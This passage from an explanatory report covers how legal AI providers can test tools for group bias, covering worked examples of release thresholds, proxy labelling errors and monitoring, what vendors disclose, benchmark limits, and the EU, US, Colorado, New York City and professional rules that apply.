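The one-point limit is a judgment about when a figure starts to change legal advice. A provider could ask lawyers how far a grant rate would have to move before they advised a client differently. The provider also needs a ceiling for each group, say 6%, so that a tool can't pass by being equally bad for everyone.

For the test set, lawyers read a random sample of orders from the courts' own records, because a sample of only the motions that the tool had recorded as granted would contain no misses. Suppose they find 1,000 granted motions from each group, and the tool missed 40 of group a's and 52 of group b's. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.0. A gap above the limit is still plausible, so the provider should hold the release and collect more data. With 4,000 granted motions per group and the same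 miss rates, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1, and the tool passes because the gap, though it almost certainly exists, is small enough to accept. At a 40% grant rate, finding 4,000 granted motions per group means reading about 10,000 orders for each.

| Decision | Choice for the motion tool |
|---|---|
| Harm | Lawyers underestimate how often judges grant motions, and clients with good motions don't file them |
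| Groups | Surname groups, men and women, people with and without a lawyer |
| Metric | Miss rate for granted motions |
| Threshold | Whole 95% interval for the gap below 2.5 points, and no group's miss rate above 6% |
| Test set | 4,000 granted motions per group, from court records |
| Who can block release | A named person outside the product team |
| Monitoring | A monthly sample, with an alert rule |

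In *Finding 'fairness' in AI*, Warren interviews Cao Xiao, then a vice president at the legal software company Relativity, who suggests identifying subgroups early and including types of legal matter as well as groups of people. Including types of matter would help here because the associations that Matthews and colleagues measured differed between areas of law.

Who has the authority to block a release matters as much as the numbers. If the manager responsible for the launch date also decides whether a gap of 2.7 points is close enough, they will probably relax the threshold. Thomson Reuters' *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article for customers, advises making "a specific person, not a committee" responsible for AI governance. That person should approve the threshold before anyone sees the results.

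### When nobody recorded race or sex

Court orders rarely state a litigant's race, so the provider has to infer it. Matthews and colleagues used the simplest proxy, the surname. A strict rule like their 90% cut-off leaves out people whose surnames are common in more than one racial group, but loosening it mislabels many of them.

Adding the person's address can improve the guess. American financial regulators have combined surname and location to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders generally may not record a borrower's race. The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group b. The litigant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 1,000 members of group b and 1 in every 1,000 other people. The probability that she belongs to group b is:

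(0.4 × 0.003) / (0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001) ≈ 67%

This assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames live in the same places. Court records are a further problem because a docket usually gives the lawyer's address when a party has a lawyer, and a prisoner's address is the prison. Location is therefore least informative for some of the people whose cases the databases already cover poorly.

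A provider can ask subscribers to volunteer their race and sex instead of guessing, then compare how well the product works for each group. But subscribers are lawyers, and the motion tool mostly affects their clients. Subscribers who answer may also differ from those who don't, and the survey will not reach anyone who cancelled because the product worked badly for them.

Errors in a proxy usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the tool misses 4% of group A's 8,000 granted motions and 10% of group B's 2,000, a true gap of 6 points, and the proxy correctly labels 90% of group A and 70% of group B.

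| Proxy's label | Motions really from group a | Motions really from group b | Missed motions | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 7,200 | 600 | 288 + 60 = 348 | 4.5% |
| Group b | 800 | 1,400 | 32 + 140 = 172 | 7.8% |

The measured gap is only 3.4 points, because each label covers a mixture of the two groups. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "a" labels that are right + share of "b" labels that are right − 1)

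Here the shares are 92.3% and 63.6%, so the measured gap is 56% of the true one. A tool with a true gap of 4 points would have a measured gap of 2.2 points and could pass the release test. A provider that knows how accurate its labels are can divide the measured gap by 0.56 to recover the true one, but only if the tool makes errors at the same rate for mislabelled people as for correctly labelled people in the same group.

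That condition may not hold. If the surname itself causes the tool's errors, members of group b with common surnames are unaffected, and dividing by 0.56 exaggerates the gap. A proxy based on location can exaggerate the gap even without that correction. Suppose one court scans its orders badly, so the tool misses 12% of granted motions there and 3% everywhere else, regardless of who filed them. That court granted 1,000 motions from group b and 500 from group a, while the other courts granted 1,000 from group b and 7,500 from group a. The true miss rates are 7.5% for group b and 3.6% for group a, a gap of 3.9 points. If the proxy labels everyone at the badly scanned court as group b and everyone else as group a, the measured gap is 9 points.

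Comparing the groups within each court would show that the scans are the cause. The provider should also check its proxy against a sample of people who have stated their own race, and see whether a second proxy produces the same result.

### Watching for change after release

A tool that passes its release test can get worse later. Sargeant notes that language model companies release updates and withdraw old versions, sometimes with little notice, and that a provider may also change its own instructions or the documents the system searches. A court could also introduce an order form with tick boxes, which could cause errors in a tool that learned from full sentences. The provider should therefore repeat the full release test after any change to the model or its instructions, and check samples in between.

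Suppose lawyers check 500 granted motions from each group every month, and the provider investigates if group b's miss rate exceeds group a's by more than 2.5 points two months in a row. If both true rates are 4%, chance produces a gap that large in about 2% of months, and in both months of a given consecutive pair about once in 2,000 times. If group b's true rate rises to 8%, the rule triggers an investigation within two months about 70% of the time. Investigating after a single month's gap would be faster, but a provider that made ten such comparisons each month could expect two or three false alarms a year.

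Monitoring a product as a whole is a poor substitute for measuring its errors by group. BigDATAwire's *Why Keeping Humans in the Loop Is Critical for Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters tracks its models' drift, precision, recall and confidence scores. These measures are useful, but overall figures can hide a problem in a small group. If a group files 5% of the motions and its miss rate doubles from 4% to 8% while everyone else's stays at 4%, the overall miss rate rises only to 4.2%. The provider would notice the doubling only if it calculated the figures for each group.

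Providers also need to act on an alert. For the motion tool, the provider could hide the statistics for the affected courts, correct the records and tell customers who had already used them. Relativity similarly says that if it finds potential bias in a model, it pauses to consider mitigations, documents its decisions and informs customers about the model's appropriate purpose and use. This promise is more specific than most companies' promises, but customers may still not learn how large the bias was.

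### What the companies say about bias

RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis and the scientific publisher Elsevier, adopted five AI principles in June 2022. One is to "prevent the creation or reinforcement of unfair bias". RELX acknowledges that an accurate system can still be biased, and says it uses procedures, extensive review, documentation and automated bias detection tools as precautions. It updated the principles in 2024 to account for generative AI. The updated version on Elsevier's *Responsible AI principles* page adds intellectual property and "meaningful" human oversight, but the principle on bias has not changed.

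LexisNexis' *Make Sure Your Legal AI Solution Adheres to Ethical AI Principles* (2024) advises law firms to ask each provider what processes it has for monitoring bias, but for its own Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis answers by listing the RELX principles. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a sister company that sells to police and other agencies, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles for Criminal Justice Solutions* in 2026. This booklet adds that the company tests and monitors for bias, but it names no metric or threshold.

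Thomson Reuters has described its process in more detail. Its *Addressing Bias in AI Report* (2023) recommended audits, checklists and other tools to developers in general, and in *Our Data and AI ethics principles* (2024) the company promises products that "treat people fairly". Carter Cousineau, who runs the company's responsible AI practice, told BigDATAwire that her team and the company's lawyers assess the risks of each proposed use of AI, including those from its data, algorithm and purpose. She said a central repository records all the company's models, and teams use a shared system called the Responsible AI Hub to see the risks of each use and work on ways to reduce them. Developers must also describe how people will oversee the model.

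A release test like the one for the motion tool could easily fit into this process, but Cousineau mentioned no maximum acceptable gap between groups and no product that had failed a test. The company's emphasis also seems to have shifted. In a 2026 article, Thomson Reuters described bias, plagiarism and privacy as the concerns that dominated the conversation a few years earlier. Its new "Fiduciary-Grade AI" standard rests on authoritative content, security, expert input and reasoning that a professional can check. Fairness is not one of these four elements, although the article lists it among the ethical standards that professionals look for.

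Providers publish far fewer results than principles and processes. The closest thing to a published result is the Thomson Reuters study by Matthews and colleagues, which did not test a product. RELX's principles, LexisNexis Risk Solutions' booklet and Thomson Reuters' 2026 article contain no figure for a gap between groups. The companies may well test carefully in private, but customers cannot tell which ones do.

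Both companies also place the final responsibility on the customer. RELX says that once it has supplied a product, the customer is the "ultimate decision-maker". Thomson Reuters says that the professional remains accountable, and advises firms to test AI on real scenarios from their own practice. It also concedes that a reviewer needs expertise, evidence, time and authority to catch errors. A lawyer who has all of these still sees only her own firm's files.

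### What public evaluations measure

Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, published in July 2026, shows how little outside evidence exists about such tools. It covers 45 AI tools that people in or around the British justice system use or are developing, including tools for courts, government departments, advice charities and the public. It mostly excludes commercial research services. Only seven tools had any public evaluation, and an eighth had one in progress. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. Some of the tools without a public evaluation may have been evaluated privately.

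Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, and academics another three. The seller commissioned the last. Six of them reported the following.

| Tool | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Caddy, which drafts replies for Citizens Advice staff | Replies in about 4 minutes; 80% good enough to pass to advisers unrevised |
| Home Office summaries of asylum interviews | Staff reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster |
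| Home Office search of asylum policy | Staff saved 37 minutes per case |
| Document review in the business courts | 85% of lawyers who responded reported no cost saving |
| Magic Notes, which transcribes social workers' meetings | Staff estimated that they saved about 7 hours a week |
| Anathem, which drafts police witness statements | No time saved, because staff had to correct the drafts |

The seventh tool is a Swansea University chatbot on children's rights, which academics evaluated with a mixture of methods. Most of the figures in the table come from staff or lawyers describing their own experience. Sargeant found no British study that broke down a tool's performance by group. The Home Office reportedly completed equality impact assessments for its two tools but has not published them.

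Scores for separate groups of users can reveal differences that an overall score hides. In an Australian study, Mistica and colleagues tested software that the charity Justice Connect used to send requests for free legal help to the right team. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 overall but only 0.54 for older people. The kind of legal problem did not explain the difference. In employment matters, one of the software's best categories, it scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander users also had a below-average score, 0.64.

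### Why a model's system card is not enough

Many legal products run on language models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a report called a system card with each major model. Both companies have used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) in past cards. In one BBQ example, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model must identify who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A second version includes the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

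The way a developer summarises the answers makes a large difference. Suppose a model answers 1,000 unclear questions and correctly says "can't tell" to 980. Of its 20 guesses, 15 follow the stereotype. BBQ's bias score for unclear questions is:

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of guesses that follow the stereotype − 1) = 0.02 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.01

The model is 98% accurate, its bias score is 1%, and three quarters of its guesses are stereotyped. A developer could correctly report any of these figures, so two developers' cards are comparable only if they report the same figure for the same questions.

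A good benchmark score is also weak evidence that a legal product is fair. A model can avoid a stereotype on BBQ by declining to guess, but a lawyer who asks what a wrist injury is worth wants a number. Sorokovikova and colleagues found that models with almost no bias on a multiple-choice test still recommended unequal salaries. A legal product also gives the model documents, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, slanted documents strongly affected the answers. A stereotype test also doesn't measure whether the motion tool can read a badly scanned order.

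A poor score on a system card is still a reason for a provider to test its product more thoroughly or choose another model. Customers can rarely use the cards this way because they often don't know which model a product uses. Providers did not disclose the model for 32 of the 45 tools in Sargeant's review.

### Reasons for secrecy

Trade secrecy is probably the most familiar reason for withholding information. Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula private, but ProPublica could measure the product's error rates. A provider could similarly publish the miss rates of its motion tool without revealing how the tool processes an order.

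A company may also fear that people will manipulate a system once they know how it works. This is a serious concern for web search, where site owners rewrite pages to rank higher. The concern is much weaker for case law, because judges write the opinions and gain little from a higher rank. In either case, a company could publish error rates without revealing its ranking formula.

Client confidentiality is a better reason to withhold test data. But the motion tool reads public court orders, so its provider could publish the test set as well as the results. For a research assistant, the provider could use invented files or let an outside auditor examine the real ones under a confidentiality agreement.

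The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can hurt the provider. A provider that publishes a gap of 1.2 points may lose customers to a rival that has never looked for one, or give evidence to someone who wants to sue. A single figure can also mislead. Magesh and colleagues reported that a Westlaw research tool hallucinated on 33% of their questions. According to Sargeant, Thomson Reuters disputed this and put the product's accuracy at roughly 90%. Readers can't reconcile such figures unless both sides publish their questions and explain what they counted as an error.

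If buyers ask every provider for the same results, providers that report honestly are at less of a disadvantage. In a policy brief on her review, Sargeant recommends that buyers in the justice system require auditability and the ability to change provider. Large law firms could do the same. They should ask for the miss rate in each group, the confidence interval for the gap, the date of the test and the version of the model, which a provider with only principles to offer could not supply.

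## What law, standards and professional rules require

As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires a provider to test a law firm's research tool for bias, so firms that want test results will have to ask for them. The strictest rules cover software for courts and for hiring. A language model that is subject to heavy duties when a judge uses it can therefore be subject to almost no duties when a lawyer uses it.

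| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duties of a research tool's provider | Duties of a law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 | None, unless the provider also intends the tool for courts or arbitrators | None for research, some for hiring tools |
| EU AI Act, staff training | In force | Yes | Yes |
| US discrimination law | In force, with less federal enforcement | Rarely any | Yes, for hiring and some treatment of clients |
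| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts in January 2027 | None | Hiring tools only |
| New York City's audit law | In force | None | Hiring tools only |
| Lawyers' conduct rules | In force, but they vary by state | None | Yes |
| NIST and ISO/IEC technical documents | Voluntary | None | None |

### Which legal tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act's main duties about bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case (European Union, 2024). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this entry. They are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end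 of 2026.

Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside the high-risk category, because a lawyer does not act on a court's behalf. If a court and a law firm in Brussels both use an assistant that reads case files and suggests precedents, only the court's assistant is high-risk, even if both run on the same model and have the same bias.

The classification depends on what the provider intends the system for, so a provider has some control over it through its marketing and instructions. A provider can't avoid the classification by requiring a judge to check the output, since human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Nor can it split one product into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together.

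For judges' tools, the draft distinguishes finding sources from interpreting them.

| Tool for a judge | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of case law | Not high-risk |
| Timeline of events from the evidence in a file | Not high-risk |
| Public case-law database that also summarises decisions and search results | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Assistant that picks precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
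| Program that drafts judgments | High-risk |

The third and fourth rows are hard to distinguish. Elsewhere, the draft gives "identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text" as an example of interpretation. A summary of search results, like a list of suggested precedents, can omit the one case that helps a prisoner. The exemption seems too generous to tools that summarise, given how strongly the retrieved documents can influence a model's answers.

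An AI research assistant used by an arbitrator is high-risk if it interprets the law and the award binds at least one party. One used by a mediator usually isn't high-risk, because mediation normally ends in a voluntary agreement.

The list also includes some other professional software, such as tools that screen job applicants, help officials examine asylum claims or score an individual's credit. It does not include tools that assess a company's credit from its financial statements, so these duties do not apply to much of what financial analysts buy.

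### The data duties and their new dates

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also identify gaps in the data and consider how to fill them.

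The provider of a court assistant in Italy, for example, might have to check whether its test cases include enough from the German-speaking courts of South Tyrol. But Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, so a provider could comply with a careful test like the one for the motion tool, and perhaps with a much weaker one.

Article 10's wording also leaves some doubt about cases missing from the collection an assistant searches to answer a question. The article covers training, validation and testing data, and this collection isn't obviously any of the three, although a gap in it can mislead a judge just as badly.

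None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to court assistants, hiring tools and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also describes the Act as applying in part.

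A provider whose system was on the market before those dates can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. However, the original Act gave systems for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030. Providers often change the language model underlying a legal assistant, so whether this counts as a significant design change could matter a great deal.

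One duty now applies to ordinary law firms. AI providers and organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the people on whom they use it. The 2026 amendment softened this rule, so firms no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge. Training staff on biased output would help a firm comply, but it wouldn't show whether the firm's own tool is biased.

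### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider can't compare error rates by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. The provider of a law firm's research tool can therefore use the permission, but under the article the extension creates no obligation to test for bias.

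To use this data, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access and reuse, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies urged in January 2026 that such data continue to be used only when strictly necessary.

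Because of these conditions, a provider should normally start with a counterfactual test that uses invented clients, which needs no real person's ethnicity. Measuring how often a tool misses real motions filed by members of each ethnic group requires data on their ethnicity or guesses based on surnames, and those guesses probably count as sensitive data too. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of special categories, so ordinary privacy rules govern comparisons by sex or age.

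Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data. This protects litigants but may make independent audits harder, because an outside auditor might have to write the test and let the provider run it.

### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, whereas disparate impact can result from a neutral rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for Black workers whose employer required a high-school diploma and test scores without showing that these were related to the jobs. An employer can defend such a practice as necessary for the job, but may still lose if it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

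These rules cover particular areas, such as employment and housing, but not legal research. Clients are only partly protected from discrimination by a firm. Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866, forbids intentional race discrimination in making contracts, so a firm may not reject a client because she is Black, but the statute doesn't cover unintended effects. If an intake tool undervalued Black clients' claims and nobody at the firm knew, a rejected client would probably have no case under Section 1981.

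In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a maker of hiring software as an agent of the employers that used it. A legal research provider is less directly involved in the final decision than a maker of hiring software, because a lawyer reads the provider's answers and then advises a client, who decides.

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. An April 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its discrimination rules for organisations that receive its funding. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

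Some states have moved the other way. Illinois has amended its human rights law so that, from January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. This partly addresses the worry that testing only creates evidence for someone who wants to sue.

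### Why a correction can be unlawful

Lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to correct a gap, as in the motion tool's separate cut-offs, would itself be disparate treatment. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex.

Discarding a test's results can also be unlawful. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

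No comparable statute governs motion predictors. A provider that only reports a forecast is also in a different position from an employer that rejects an applicant. But a law firm that used race-specific scores to choose clients would be making contracts partly on the basis of race, which Section 1981 forbids.

Changes that apply the same rule to everyone are easier to defend. If poor scans cause the motion tool's errors, the provider can improve the scans for every litigant. Before release, it can also choose between two equally accurate models by picking the one with smaller disparities between groups. Removing the race direction inside a model, as Karvonen and Marks did, is probably also easier to defend because nobody gets a separate cut-off. However, courts have had few chances to consider this method.

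### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came close to regulating AI in legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have regulated important decisions about consumers in several areas, including "a legal service". It would have required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

The AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and Enterprise DNA, a business blog, reports that the US Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the 2024 act was due to start, so the original never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

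The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's legal challenge could delay it. Unlike the act it replaces, the new law does not list legal services among the decisions it covers. It also excludes databases, search, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it also drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

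A Colorado law firm that uses software to rank job applicants will still have to notify them and, within 30 days of a rejection that the software materially influenced, explain the software's role. The developer must tell the firm about the product's intended uses, training data and known limitations. A rejected applicant can ask for human review, where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

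This definition of review is demanding, and it fits what experiments suggest reviewers need. But neither company has to measure whether the software rejects one group more often. Existing discrimination law provides the stronger incentive. Complying with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim. Courts must divide fault between developer and user, and neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

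The act treats insurers as compliant if they fall under Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. Otherwise, an insurer that used an analytics tool to decide an injury claim would seem to have the same duties, because insurance claims are on the act's list. Hospitals and other organisations under the federal health privacy law mostly need to give patients only a general notice that they use such technology.

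### New York City's mandatory audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to make companies measure bias. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

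The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other laws.

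Suppose a law firm uses one tool to screen applicants for two jobs.

| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation associate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Document reviewer | 60 of 100 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 160 of 300 (53%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | 1.00 |

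The combined audit shows perfect equality, yet the tool fails the four-fifths rule badly for the better-paid job. Stanford researchers reported in 2026 that hiring tools can pass while disparities remain, and pooling jobs is one way this can happen. Lichtenberg reports disparities in individual positions that an average could hide, which suggests that this may be common.

The ratio can also look reassuring when nearly everyone passes. If a tool advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, even though the tool rejects the second group five times as often.

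An impact ratio would also be a poor test of legal analytics, because it expresses demographic parity as a fraction. The motion predictor with equal precision and miss rates would have a ratio of 0.60, so a city that applied the New York audit to litigation tools would flag it.

Few employers appear to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in decisions to need an audit. An outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it.

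Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. A law that depends on complaints is poorly suited to bias that no single applicant can see. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

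### What lawyers' own rules require

Professional rules come closest to covering legal research, but they bind lawyers, who cannot see most of the evidence about whether a tool is biased. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model conduct rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, keep client information confidential, supervise staff who use the tool, and check its output as closely as the tool and task require. The opinion warns that biased training data may lead to discriminatory results, but does not explain how lawyers should test for them.

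In one of its examples, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if she has already checked the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but a set small enough for one lawyer to read will seldom be large enough to show whether the summaries are worse for one group of people.

The ABA's Model Rule 8.4(g) forbids conduct related to the practice of law that a lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" is discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, disability or socioeconomic status. An unnoticed slant in a summary would be unlikely to meet that standard, but continuing to use an intake tool after its provider had disclosed a large racial gap might. The rule does not limit a lawyer's ability to accept or decline clients under the ordinary rules, which weakens it where a biased claim valuation could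 do the most harm. The ABA's model rules and opinions are not binding by themselves, and many states have not adopted 8.4(g).

The California bar's 2023 guidance on generative AI connects the state's anti-discrimination rule to tools that screen potential clients or employees. It advises firms to set up policies and mechanisms to identify, report and address possible bias. A firm could do this by collecting reports of slanted answers from all its lawyers, who together would notice more than any one of them could.

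Solicitors in England and Wales must act in a way that encourages equality, diversity and inclusion. The Equality Act 2010, a general law, is more powerful. It forbids indirect discrimination, the counterpart to disparate impact, in services as well as in employment. An English firm whose intake tool put women at a particular disadvantage would have to show that using it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. American firms usually face no such test when choosing clients.

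### What the technical documents ask for

Technical standards could supply the methods that these rules leave out. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the sources of bias into systemic, statistical and human, and warns developers against treating bias as purely statistical. In legal research, the courts' habit of posting only some rulings would be a systemic source, an unrepresentative training sample would be a statistical one, and a reviewer's deference to the software would be a human one.

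NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It sets no numerical limit, and NIST cannot enforce it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so federal support for NIST's work on fairness and bias is uncertain.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several relevant documents. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including fairness metrics that compare error rates. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) explains how to treat unwanted bias, but only in models that predict a category (classification) or a number (regression). It therefore suits tools that predict rulings on motions or estimate settlements better than tools that rank cases or write summaries.

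ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages AI, and an outside body can certify a company against it. A certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and handling risks, but not how large a gap it found in any product.
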